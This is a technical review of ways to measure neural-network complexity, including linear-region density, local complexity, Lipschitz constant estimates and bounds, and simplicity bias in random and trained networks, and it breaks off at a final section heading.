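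Labels matter too. When Humayun and colleagues gave MNIST images random labels, a larger training set prolonged the rise and delayed the final fall. Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, counted every region across an entire square input domain for a network with three layers of 32 neurons, trained on evenly spread inputs with random labels. The square contained about 1,150 regions before training. After 50,000 epochs, it contained 2,455 regions with 200 training examples, 4,212 with 500, and only 35 with 10,000. The network could no longer fit the largest sets, so a low count over the whole domain can be a sign that the network failed to learn.

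### A formula for the density of creases

Patel and Montúfar gave local complexity a definition precise enough for theorems. They add independent Gaussian noise to every bias, which shifts the creases slightly. The density at an input x is the expected amount of crease inside a small ball around x, divided by the volume of the ball, in the limit as the ball shrinks. In two dimensions, the amount of crease is a length, and in three it is an area. Local complexity, LC, is the average density over the data distribution. They show that

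LC ≈ Σᵢ E[‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) 1ᵢ(x)].

Here zᵢ(x) is the weighted sum that enters neuron i, and ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy threshold at which the neuron switches. The last factor is 1 if a path of active neurons connects neuron i to the output, and 0 otherwise. The expectation is over the data and the noise.

A single neuron with one input shows where the formula comes from. If z(x) = wx and the threshold is b, the crease is at x = b/w. When b has density ρ, the crease has density |w|ρ(wx) at x. A neuron therefore adds most to local complexity where z(x) is close to the threshold and changes steeply with x.

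Patel and Montúfar also prove a lower bound on local complexity. The bound contains the average slope of the network's raw output at the data, divided by the largest Lipschitz constant among the later parts of the network. Low local complexity therefore limits the average slope if the later layers do not amplify changes too much. The bound includes correction terms, and it needs some correction because a steep affine function has a large slope but no creases.

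Their experiments show that the proviso matters. They trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images and measured local complexity and the average slope at test images. With initial weights twice the usual size, both dropped late in training. With weights of the usual size, local complexity still dropped but the slope sometimes rose, which they trace to growing Lipschitz constants in the later layers. Raw outputs, before the softmax, can therefore become steeper at the data while creases become rarer there. So we cannot tell from the dip in transitions whether the raw outputs in the ellipse experiment were flatter near the training images.

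Another theorem relates local complexity to the rank of each layer's Jacobian, which is the number of independent input directions to which the layer responds. In an artificial regression task, the correlation between local complexity and rank over training ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 in the second to fourth layers. On MNIST, the rank changed in a more complicated way.

Patel and Montúfar also derive an upper bound on local complexity from the size of the weights. Their proof bounds the neurons' slopes at every input and, as they acknowledge, does not use the data distribution. Through this bound, small weights can therefore help explain why creases are sparse in general, but not why they are sparser near the training data than elsewhere.

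### Density along a data manifold

Points near an image in pixel space are mostly noisy versions of it, so measuring a network there is different from measuring it along a path through realistic images. Many researchers assume that realistic images lie near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. In *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, Tiwari and Konidaris (2023) studied the boundaries between a network's linear regions on such a surface.

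For networks with random weights, they prove that the expected density of creases along the surface is at most a constant times the number of neurons. The constant depends on the architecture, the distribution of the biases and the geometry of the surface. They also trained networks with 26 neurons on data from a circle. The number of regions on the circle stayed close to 26 during training, and it stayed proportional to the number of neurons when they placed the circle in a higher-dimensional space.

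Their comparison on and off a manifold used MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art. The image generator StyleGAN produced two faces and a series of 100 images that changed gradually from one to the other. Joining successive images gave an approximate path along the manifold, and a straight line between the two faces gave a path off it. The density of linear regions was lower along the manifold than off it, a difference in the same direction as on the MNIST ellipses.

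The evidence is limited, however. The classifier had only two hidden layers, with 256 and 64 neurons, and Tiwari and Konidaris trained it on random labels, so it had no real distinction between faces to learn. The path along the manifold is also longer than the straight line between the same endpoints, so a lower density of crossings per unit of length does not necessarily mean fewer crossings in total.

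### Linear regions are not equal

All these counts give a boundary where the slope barely changes the same weight as one where it changes sharply. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, argued that this makes the density of linear regions a poor measure of how nonlinear a function is. They proposed absolute deviation instead, which is the area between the network's output along a line segment in input space and the straight line joining its values at the two ends.

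The hat function has two linear regions between 0 and 1 and a deviation of 0.5. A function whose slope is 1 up to ½ and 1.01 from there to 1 also has two linear regions, but its deviation is 0.00125, which is 400 times smaller.

Gamba and colleagues measured density and deviation along 1,024 closed paths near the CIFAR training images, each connecting slightly shifted copies of one image. They tested ResNet18 and VGG8, an eight-layer convolutional network, and located creases with an algorithm that finds the next one directly instead of relying on evenly spaced samples. The rank correlation between density and deviation, which would be 1 if the paths had the same order on both measures, ranged from −0.15 to 0.27.

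The problem was clearer with incorrect labels. When Gamba and colleagues replaced some or all CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, deviation rose on almost every path in both networks. Density rose on most paths in ResNet18 but on almost none in VGG8. In ResNet18 with 20% of the labels corrupted, density kept rising as the network was widened, while deviation peaked at about the width where the network could first fit every training label and then fell, as did the test error. Many creases in the wider networks must therefore have separated nearly identical affine pieces.

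The objection does not overturn comparisons within a single network, because the number of neurons is the same near the data and far from it, so network size cannot create the difference. But the creases could be sharper in one place than in another. Novak and colleagues recognized this and described a curvature measure that adds up the change in the Jacobian at each crease, but they counted transitions instead, partly because the full measure required a lot of computation. Gamba and colleagues took all their measurements near training images. Measuring absolute deviation along paths both near the data and far from it would show whether regions with fewer creases are also less nonlinear.

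### Measurements on transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, aren't piecewise affine as a whole, so they have no linear regions in the strict sense. They represent each token (a word, part of a word or single character) as a vector called an embedding, and combine information from different tokens through attention, which includes a softmax, a smooth nonlinear function. Many also use smooth activation functions.

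Humayun and colleagues instead counted sign changes in the fully connected layers of a small GPT, a transformer that predicts the next character. They did this on a flat slice of the embedding space through three training points. After 197 training steps, local complexity was very high near the points. After 372,759 steps, it was concentrated away from them, especially in the deeper layers. They saw a similar late shift in a transformer trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. In that model, the shift coincided with grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after the network has fit its training data.

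Training a transformer also moves the embeddings. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) interprets grokking partly as inputs outside the training set moving through the regions of embedding space. Local complexity at a token may therefore change because the creases have moved or because the token's embedding has moved.

More recent work measures much larger language models on ordinary text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computes Jacobians from the middle to the last block of four models, the largest of them Qwen3-14B, on 96 prompts that include encyclopedia articles, code and dialogue. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes 1,000 Jacobians for each of 32 layers in Llama, OLMo and Gemma models. It isolates each layer and treats the last token as the only one, so these Jacobians omit the influence of the surrounding text. Both papers measure on-data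 complexity, and comparing it with complexity at remote inputs would require the same calculation on, for example, random strings of tokens.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses linear maps to reproduce a model's output for a given input sequence almost exactly. The method holds parts of the calculation fixed at their values for that sequence, and it needs new maps for every sequence. Because the maps don't describe how the output changes around each input, they don't show that the model is simple there.

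The softmax would also complicate a comparison between ordinary text and random tokens. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) derives an exact formula for the Jacobian norm of a language model's output probabilities with respect to its final hidden state. If token i has probability pᵢ and output vector wᵢ, the squared norm is

Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − w̄‖²,

where w̄ is the average of the output vectors weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The norm is then 0.5 when two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.002 when one has probability 0.999 and the other 0.001. But it is also only about 0.0045 when 50,000 tokens are all equally likely. A low norm on random text could therefore mean that the model has no idea what comes next, even if its raw outputs change steeply.

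## Lipschitz constants: estimates at data points and bounds on the whole domain

The measurements so far don't establish how steep a network is at untested inputs. The Lipschitz constant over the whole domain is the largest slope anywhere, so knowing it would limit how steep the network could be at those inputs. Sampling can only give a lower bound on this constant, so an upper bound has to come from the network's weights.

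### A chain of four quantities

Khromov and Singh add an upper bound to the chain of inequalities described earlier:

largest slope at the sampled inputs
≤ largest slope on the support and its neighborhood
≤ Lipschitz constant over the whole domain
≤ product of the layer norms.

The slope at an input here is the spectral norm of the Jacobian of the raw outputs, before any softmax. The second quantity is called the effective Lipschitz constant. The last inequality follows from the chain rule. At any input, the Jacobian is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with zeros in the rows of neurons that are off. No matrix stretches a vector by more than its spectral norm, so the product of the weight matrices' norms bounds the slope at every input. This bound is easy to compute and requires no data.

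The first step can be loose because a sample can miss the steepest inputs in the support. The second can be loose no matter how large the sample is, as with the earlier function A, which has slope 0 throughout the data and slope 5 outside it.

The product of norms is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU blocks it. For the hat function, the product is too large. The first layer multiplies the input by 2 and by 4, which gives a norm of √20, and the second layer subtracts one result from the other, which gives a norm of √2. The product is √40, or about 6.3, but the slope never exceeds 2, because the neurons' contributions of 2 and −4 partly cancel where both are on. Each further copy of the hat in a composition multiplies the overestimate by √10, so with ten copies the bound is 100,000 times too large.

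### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

For a ReLU network defined on all of d-dimensional space, the Lipschitz constant is the largest slope on any linear region. Listing the regions and comparing their slopes would give the constant, but there may be far too many regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, bound their number by the order of n^(hd) for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of up to n neurons each. They also prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can do fundamentally better than this enumeration in general. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, approximating it within any fixed factor is also NP-hard.

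A simple network shows why the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Let f(x) be the sum of ReLU(wᵢ·x) over n neurons, where wᵢ is the weight vector of neuron i. At any input, the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, use the fact that the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the wᵢ. Thirty neurons have about a billion subsets. Faster methods exist when the input dimension d is small, but Das and colleagues prove that the running time must still grow roughly as n raised to a multiple of d.

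Computing a deep network's Lipschitz constant is hard even when the network has a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that, for networks that take one number between 0 and 1, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than 22/21, or about 5%, unless P = NP. The proof uses the hat function, which a deep network can apply repeatedly to fold the interval into exponentially many pieces.

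These results concern the hardest networks, and others may be more predictable. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study very wide networks with random weights and no biases. With high probability, the slope at any one fixed input is smaller than the whole-domain constant by a factor of at most about √(1 + ln L), where L is the number of hidden layers. For 20 layers, this factor is 2 times a fixed constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. This holds for Euclidean distance. If distance is the sum of the changes in all coordinates, the slope at one input no longer gives a matching estimate of the whole-domain constant. In networks where the bound holds, a large difference in slope between the data and the rest of the domain would therefore have to come from training.

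### Estimates for trained networks

Khromov and Singh tested how far the sample estimate falls below the largest slope on the domain, starting with a case small enough to search densely. They drew 45 training points from three overlapping Gaussian distributions in the plane, one per class, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons until it classified every point correctly. The largest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 at a million points spread over the square from −5 to 5 in each coordinate. The product of norms was 389.1. The sample estimate was therefore 6% below the result of the dense search, while the product of norms was 2.7 times that result. The steepest slopes lay along the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points.

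For larger networks, the product bound is too loose to be useful. In ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the bound exceeded the sample estimate by about 40 orders of magnitude. The bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. According to Khromov and Singh's fitted trends, it rose about 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90, while the largest slope in a sample of 200,000 images rose by about 22%.

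They then looked between the data points for inputs where the function was steeper. For a small network trained on MNIST1D, a digit-like dataset whose inputs are lists of 40 numbers, they evaluated about a million weighted averages of pairs of examples. The largest slope was much closer to the sample estimate than to the product bound. For ResNet18, they took the 1,000 ImageNet training images with the steepest slopes and averaged every pair. The distribution of slopes was higher than for the training images, but by less than a factor of two.

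Another test used adversarial examples, inputs that an algorithm has changed slightly to make the network wrong. Khromov and Singh altered CIFAR-10 training images by a distance of up to 0.5 and measured the slopes of six convolutional networks:

| Network width | Largest slope, original images | Largest slope, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.3 | 139.5 |
| 7 | 633.7 | 658.0 |
| 10 | 756.4 | 739.0 |
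| 20 | 172.2 | 173.1 |
| 30 | 123.6 | 129.1 |
| 40 | 106.4 | 102.1 |

The largest slope rose in three networks and fell in three, never by more than 6%. But the attack was designed to find wrong answers, and a direct search for steep slopes might have found higher ones. The estimates also changed little when Gaussian noise was added to the MNIST1D training inputs as an out-of-distribution test.

### How far these tests reach

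Khromov and Singh conclude that the sample estimate is faithful to the effective Lipschitz constant, the one for the support and its neighborhood. Their results support this as a rough approximation, but the estimate grows with the sample size. For ResNet18, the maximum averaged 220.5 across random sets of 50,000 training images and 262.2 across sets of 400,000, and it was roughly 279 on the full training set of about 1.3 million. Since the estimate was still rising with sample size, it is probably below the maximum over the support.

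The evidence about the whole domain is much weaker. The toy experiment provides little, even though Khromov and Singh also searched a square twice as wide and again got 144.2. Their fully connected networks have no biases, so, as in the ellipse experiment, only the direction of an input affects the slope, and any slope in the larger square must also occur in the smaller one. The 45 training points surround the origin and are on average 8 degrees apart in direction, so hardly any of the domain is far in direction from the data. An image network, by contrast, has thousands of input dimensions, and its training images cover almost none of the possible directions.

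The averaged images don't reach the rest of the domain either, since they lie inside the convex hull of the data. The adversarial images almost certainly leave the hull, but by no more than 0.5. The noise test can go farther, but it used only networks with one hidden layer and 40-dimensional inputs. Random noise is also an inefficient way to find a maximum. If a network were much steeper on a millionth of the domain than elsewhere, a few thousand noisy inputs would almost certainly miss that region.

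The gap of 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50 is therefore hard to interpret. The true constant lies somewhere inside it, but the product can be far too high, as with compositions of the hat function, and the sample estimate can be far too low, as with function A. Khromov and Singh have good reason to disregard the product as an estimate, but this doesn't establish that the true constant is close to the sample estimate.

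A transformer's Lipschitz constant can be finite near the data but infinite over the whole input domain. Standard attention, like x³ sin x on the real line, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it computes its weights from products of token vectors and its sensitivity can grow with the size of those vectors. Khromov and Singh could therefore give only sample estimates for vision transformers.

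In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the attention and limited the weight matrices throughout training so that the transformer had a finite Lipschitz bound. A language model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21% of tokens in held-out internet text. They had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ to match an ordinary transformer's accuracy of 39.4%. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model with this looser bound exceeded 160, while the largest in the ordinary transformer was 148,480. They infer that the model operates far from its worst case on real text, but it is unknown whether any input comes close to that worst case.

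Upper bounds are more useful for small regions, where many neurons stay on or off. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes bounds for small balls around MNIST images. Such a bound can certify a radius within which no change to the image alters the predicted class. The certified radii were on average 6.14 times as large as those from a trivial bound. Local bounds therefore give a useful guarantee about complexity near the data, which samples and whole-domain bounds do not.

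### Reading slopes from bias updates

*What training reveals about neural network complexity* (Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka, 2021) infers a network's slopes from how its weights change during training. The method relies on the biases of the first layer, which computes W₁x + b₁ before its ReLUs, where W₁ is its weight matrix and b₁ its list of biases. A small change δ in the input has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network as changing the biases by W₁δ. The network's sensitivity to these biases therefore reveals its sensitivity to the input.

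Stochastic gradient descent, which here updates the weights after each training example, makes this sensitivity visible. For a network with one output, the size of each bias update is the learning rate α, times the sensitivity of the loss to the output, ε, times the sensitivity of the output to the biases. Dividing by the first two factors leaves the third:

u = ‖change in b₁‖ / (αε).

The slope at that training example lies between u times the smallest and u times the largest singular value of W₁, which are the least and greatest factors by which W₁ stretches a vector. If the loss is half the squared error, ε is the size of the prediction error. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, the prediction error is 0.2 and the biases move by 0.0006. Then u = 0.0006 / (0.001 × 0.2) = 3, and if W₁ is the identity matrix, the slope is exactly 3.

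Adding u over many steps gives the normalized length of the path that the biases take during training. Loukas and colleagues trained five-layer networks to fit waves of four frequencies from 100 points each. They also trained convolutional networks to distinguish dogs from airplanes after randomizing up to 60% of the labels. The path in each epoch was longer for higher frequencies and for noisier labels, as the theorem predicts if harder tasks require steeper functions. These measurements concern on-data complexity, since every update comes from a training example.

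### Regions without training points

To extend the result to other inputs, Loukas and colleagues break the network into paths that each pass through one neuron in every hidden layer. A path is open at an input if all its neurons are on. The gradient at an input is the sum of the open paths' contributions, each of which is a product of weights that does not depend on the input. Two inputs with the same open paths therefore have the same gradient.

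Write s(x) for the list that has a 1 for every open path at x and a 0 for every closed one. If the list at a new input is a combination of lists at training points,

s(x) = a₁s(x₁) + … + aₖs(xₖ),

then its gradient is the same combination of their gradients, and its slope is at most the sum of |aᵢ| times the slope at xᵢ. The full theorem chooses the coefficients that give the lowest bound and replaces the slopes with measured bias updates. It includes a correction for weights that are still changing, but it assumes that the training points have settled into fixed activation patterns.

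In the hat function, each path is a single neuron. Training points at ¼ and ¾ have the lists (1, 0) and (1, 1), with slopes of 2 and −2. Subtracting the first list from the second gives (0, 1), so the second neuron alone must contribute a slope of −4. These two points determine the slope for every possible pattern. If all the training points were between 0 and ½, every list would be (1, 0), and no multiple of it equals (1, 1). The theorem would then give no bound above ½. It could not give one, because the second neuron would be off at every training point, and changing its output weight would not affect the fit.

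A bound is guaranteed for every conceivable pattern only if the training lists span the whole space of lists. This requires at least as many training points as paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons has 200 paths, while one with four such layers has 1.6 billion, far more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. The requirement can be stricter than necessary because some patterns may not occur at any input, but identifying the patterns that do occur is difficult in a large network.

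Loukas and colleagues mapped the bound for a network with two hidden layers, trained on 200 points from a wave. The bound was about four times the true slope in the empty regions where the theorem applied. The theorem gave no prediction in the other empty regions, and they acknowledge that it does not explain the network's global behavior.

### What Dropout adds

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. This deactivates some of the paths through the network that a training example would otherwise activate, so successive updates reflect the slopes of many different combinations of paths. If the bias updates stay small throughout, large contributions are unlikely to be cancelling each other out.

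Loukas and colleagues turn this into a bound for binary classifiers trained with a dropout probability of ½. The bound is proportional to the largest normalized bias update and to the logarithm of the number of neurons, whereas the product of norms can grow exponentially with depth. They estimate that their bound exceeds the true constant by at most a logarithmic factor if certain other quantities stay moderate.

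If the predicted probabilities on the training set stay between μ and 1 − μ, the bound is inversely proportional to μ(1 − μ). It is also inversely proportional to the share of training examples for which the least active neuron is on. If the probabilities reach 0.99 and that neuron is on for one example in ten, these two terms alone multiply the bound by about 1,000. The analysis uses an unusual form of Dropout, which switches neurons off at the end of the forward pass instead of during it. In deep networks, this is not equivalent to the usual form.

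They use the slope bound to derive a limit on the difference between the training error and the expected error. The limit is on the order of √(K/N), plus a term for the chance of an unlucky sample, where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of balls of a certain radius needed to cover the data manifold. Steeper networks require smaller balls. On a k-dimensional manifold, halving the radius multiplies K by about 2ᵏ, so the guarantee weakens quickly unless k is small. Slopes away from the manifold do not affect the limit.

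The strongest assumption is that every path open at any input under consideration is also open at some training point. Loukas and colleagues need this only on the data manifold, where it may be reasonable. A guarantee for the whole domain would require the assumption to hold everywhere, including at inputs that look nothing like the data and may open paths that no training point opens.

They suggest deleting neurons that are never on for the training data, because these do not affect the output. That is true at the training points, but not necessarily elsewhere. If all the training points for the hat function lie below ½, deleting the second neuron leaves every training output unchanged. At x = 1, however, the output changes from 0 to 2, and beyond that the function keeps rising instead of falling.

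## Simplicity bias measured over every input, on grids and on image samples

A network that takes seven bits has only 128 possible inputs, so researchers can compute its output on every one instead of estimating its behavior on unseen inputs. Much of the evidence for simplicity bias comes from domains this small. Researchers who moved on to photographs had to change the measure of complexity as well as the inputs, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

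### Every output of a seven-bit network

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons and recorded its 128 outputs as a string. They repeated this up to 10 billion times and counted how often each string appeared. If all 2¹²⁸ strings had the same probability, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, the same one would almost certainly never turn up twice. Instead, some turned up again and again. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function with rank r was close to

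P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸).

The logarithm is about 89, so the formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the hundredth about 0.011%. The fit is impressive because the formula has no adjustable parameters. But 10 billion samples are too few to test it at probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰, so the estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude is an extrapolation.

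All the functions with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. They also tended to have short logical expressions and to be less sensitive to flipped input bits.

Some of this bias is a bias toward lopsided functions, which give nearly all inputs the same output. Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe a proof for the perceptron, a network with no hidden layers, in *Supplementary Information*. If its weights are random and it has no bias term, every possible number of ones among its outputs is equally likely. Only one table contains no ones, so that table has a probability of about 1/128. About 2.4 × 10³⁷ tables contain 64 ones, and those that a perceptron can produce have a combined probability of about 1/128. Lopsidedness doesn't explain all of the bias, because among tables with equal numbers of zeros and ones, the alternating string 0101… was much more common than the average.

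A function with a short description can still have a low probability, because the formula for P(f) gives only an upper limit. For example, with five input bits, the function that returns 1 exactly when the last two bits agree has the output string 1001 repeated eight times. Mingard and colleagues never saw this function in 100 million random networks.

### The critical sample ratio

To test larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 CIFAR10 images and recorded the label, 0 or 1, that a four-layer convolutional network with random weights gave each one. They measured complexity with the critical sample ratio rather than by compressing the list of labels, because the result of compression would depend on the order of the images, and photographs have no natural order.

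Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, introduced this ratio to estimate how densely a network's decision boundaries lie around its data. An input x is a critical sample if the network predicts a different class at some point x̂ in a small box around it:

class(x̂) ≠ class(x), with |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for every coordinate i.

The critical sample ratio is the share of sampled inputs that are critical. It depends on the predicted classes, not the true ones, so an image can count as critical whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

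Arpit and colleagues search the box for x̂ with an algorithm that moves every coordinate by a fixed step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and adds random noise so that it does not get stuck where the gradient is zero. If a coordinate leaves the box, the algorithm moves it back to the edge. It stops when the predicted class changes. The search can miss a small region of another class, so the measured ratio may be lower than the true one. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the ratio at validation images was much higher for networks trained on random labels or random inputs than for networks trained on real data.

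For seven-bit functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced the box with the seven strings that differ from x in one bit. Some simple functions show what this version of the ratio measures:

| Function of seven bits | Critical inputs | One-bit flips that change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 only if every bit is 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Copy of the last bit | 100% | 14.3% |
| 1 if the number of ones is odd (parity) | 100% | 100% |

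All four functions have very short descriptions, yet their ratios range from the minimum to the maximum. The ratio is also the same for copying a bit and for parity, because one sensitive bit is enough to make an input critical. It measures how close inputs are to a decision boundary, and a boundary can be close to every input even if the rule is trivial.

### What changed between bits and photographs

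Valle Pérez and colleagues also calculated the probabilities differently in the CIFAR10 experiment. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to give 1,000 images two labels, far too many for any particular labeling to turn up often enough to estimate its probability by counting. They instead used a Gaussian process, because the raw outputs of an infinitely wide random network at any fixed set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. They checked this approximation on sets of ten MNIST images, which are small enough for direct counting, and it agreed closely with the frequencies from 10 million random networks.

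Across 250 random networks, labelings with a high probability came with a low critical sample ratio. This is similar to the seven-bit result, but here the probability is a property of the labeling of the 1,000 images, while the ratio measures how the particular network behaves near those images. In the seven-bit experiment, every neighbor of an input is also in the table, so the table of outputs determines the ratio. A box around a photograph contains altered images that are not among the 1,000, so two networks can agree on all 1,000 labels and still have different ratios.

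The experiment supports the claim that random networks whose labelings of these photographs are probable also tend to give nearby images the same labels. It does not estimate description length, on the photographs or elsewhere. The two measures may go together here, as they do for seven-bit functions, but Mingard and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet made such comparisons for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

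### Separating the network from the data

A bias in random networks would be of limited interest if training erased it. Mingard and colleagues studied its effect with Bayes' rule, which separates what the architecture contributes from what the data contribute. The prior is the earlier P(f) for random networks. The likelihood is 1 if f gives the correct output on every example in the training set S, and 0 otherwise. The posterior, the probability of f given the training set, is then

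P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for functions that fit, and 0 for the rest. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The data only eliminate functions, so if one interpolant is a thousand times as likely as another before training, it is still a thousand times as likely afterward.

Averaged over training sets of m examples, the posterior is approximately proportional to P(f)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where ε is the share of all 128 inputs on which f is wrong. A function with an error of 10% has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples. It can still have a higher posterior probability than a correct function if its prior probability is more than 850 times as high.

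To vary the prior, they used the tanh activation function, a smooth S-shaped curve, in networks with ten layers of 40 neurons. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 (before scaling for layer width), random networks were spread almost evenly over the range of complexities. With a standard deviation of 8, nearly all computed complex functions, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. They multiplied each prior by the likelihood to predict the complexity of networks trained by a variant of stochastic gradient descent on part of the Boolean domain, and the predictions matched the main trends.

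This agreement suggests that gradient descent finds each function that fits the training data with a probability roughly proportional to its prior probability. It is good evidence that a bias defined over a whole domain can persist through training, at least when the domain has 128 inputs.

Even here, the "whole domain" means only the corners of a seven-dimensional cube, although the network's formula accepts any seven real numbers. For MNIST, a function means only the labels on the training and test images. With 1,000 test images and ten classes, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ functions fit a given training set. The likelihood was too hard to calculate for a system this large, so Mingard and colleagues instead measured the critical sample ratio of 20,000 random networks at 1,000 MNIST images. Doubling the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 2 made high ratios much more common, and networks that started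 with larger weights also made more test errors after training. The only link between this pattern and the Boolean one is their resemblance.

One of the paper's referees was concerned about the gap between these settings, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The referee called the seven-bit setting extremely unrealistic and proposed limiting the question in the title to small networks on seven Boolean variables. The authors replied by comparing their model to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of a magnet from which physicists have learned a great deal. They added that the results hardly changed for much larger networks. Another referee defended the choice of a small, controllable problem but wanted the larger experiments to be more prominent.

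The comparison with physics is reasonable, and the objection that neural networks do not learn Boolean functions is weak, since these networks did. But making the network larger does not address the concern about the domain, because even an infinitely wide network that takes seven bits has only 128 outputs to record.

### Random networks on a grid

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied networks with continuous inputs. They drew random weights and evaluated each network on a regular grid in the box [−1, 1]ᵈ. In their main experiments, d was 2, so they could display each function as a grayscale picture.

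One of their measures breaks the picture down into waves. If cₖ is the strength of the waves with frequency k, the complexity is the average frequency weighted by strength:

C = Σ k cₖ / Σ cₖ.

A function made of equally strong waves with frequencies 1 and 9 scores 5, the average of the two. Two other measures were a similar average over polynomials of increasing order and the size of the Lempel-Ziv dictionary for the list of outputs. The measures agreed closely.

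Nearly all random ReLU networks had low complexity, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or the weights larger. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low. Multiplying the outputs of neurons together raised it, even in ReLU networks. Layer width had no effect. Teney and colleagues conclude that an architecture is biased toward a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. They also built a network out of sine waves that has no bias toward any frequency, and with random weights its functions look like white noise.

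Larger weights affect ReLU networks differently from tanh networks. Doubling all the weights in a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by eight everywhere, which leaves C unchanged because C is a ratio. Doubling the weights of a tanh network makes each S-shaped curve steeper, which changes the shape of the function.

Random ReLU networks are almost all simple on a two-dimensional grid, but they range widely in complexity on seven-bit inputs. One likely reason is that neighboring points on a fine grid are so close that a continuous function changes little from one to the next, whereas neighboring corners of the seven-bit cube are far apart. The measurement region can therefore affect how common simple functions appear to be, as well as how complex a given function is.

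### Where grids fail

A grid misses whatever happens between its points. Detecting a wave takes at least two points per cycle, so ten points along an axis cannot reveal anything faster than about five cycles. The earlier function A, which zigzags outside its data interval, is an extreme example. Its teeth are 0.2 wide and touch zero at both ends. On a grid of 101 points from −10 to 10, spaced 0.2 apart, every point lands either where two teeth meet or in the flat stretch, so the recorded function is zero everywhere and its measured complexity is the lowest possible.

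A finer grid solves the problem in one or two dimensions. With ten points per axis, a two-dimensional grid has 100 points, a seven-dimensional one has 10 million, and a grid for 784-pixel images has 10⁷⁸⁴. Even the coarsest usable grid, with two brightness levels per pixel, has about 10²³⁶ images, because one level per pixel would leave only a single image. No computer could evaluate a network on either image grid. One could place a two-dimensional grid on a flat slice through a few photographs, but the results would hold only for that slice.

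Teney and colleagues extended their work to sequences without using a grid. They started an untrained transformer language model, GPT-2, with one random token and had it generate 100 more, choosing the most probable token each time. Averaged over 1,000 sequences, complexity was fairly low with the standard architecture, and changing the activation function raised or lowered it much as in the smaller networks. After the first token, however, each model received only its own output. Low complexity here means that the model tends to repeat itself when continuing its own text, but it might respond in complicated ways to text from another source.

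### Tasks that need complexity

If the architecture sets the level of complexity, that level can be too low for a task. Teney and colleagues trained networks on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The correct label is 1 when the sum of the list, divided by M, leaves a remainder of at most M/2. They used M = 10, 7 and 4, and the label alternates faster when M is smaller. ReLU networks could fit the training examples perfectly in every version, but they did well on new examples only when M was 10. Some networks with other activations succeeded on all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each activation. The harder versions needed a larger constant, which also made the random networks more complex.

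In another task, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a colored band, and both the digit and the color's intensity predicted the training label. Networks with low initial complexity relied on the color rule, which was simpler, and did badly when the color no longer matched the label. Accuracy on the digits was highest at an intermediate complexity and fell beyond that. Nothing in the training data indicated which rule the researchers wanted, so the simplest interpolant was a poor choice here.

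These experiments show that complexity measured on random networks can help predict which tasks a trained network will handle. But a single score leaves out much of what distinguishes one function from another, and matching the complexity was not enough for some activations, which failed even with a tuned constant.

### Distance to a different answer

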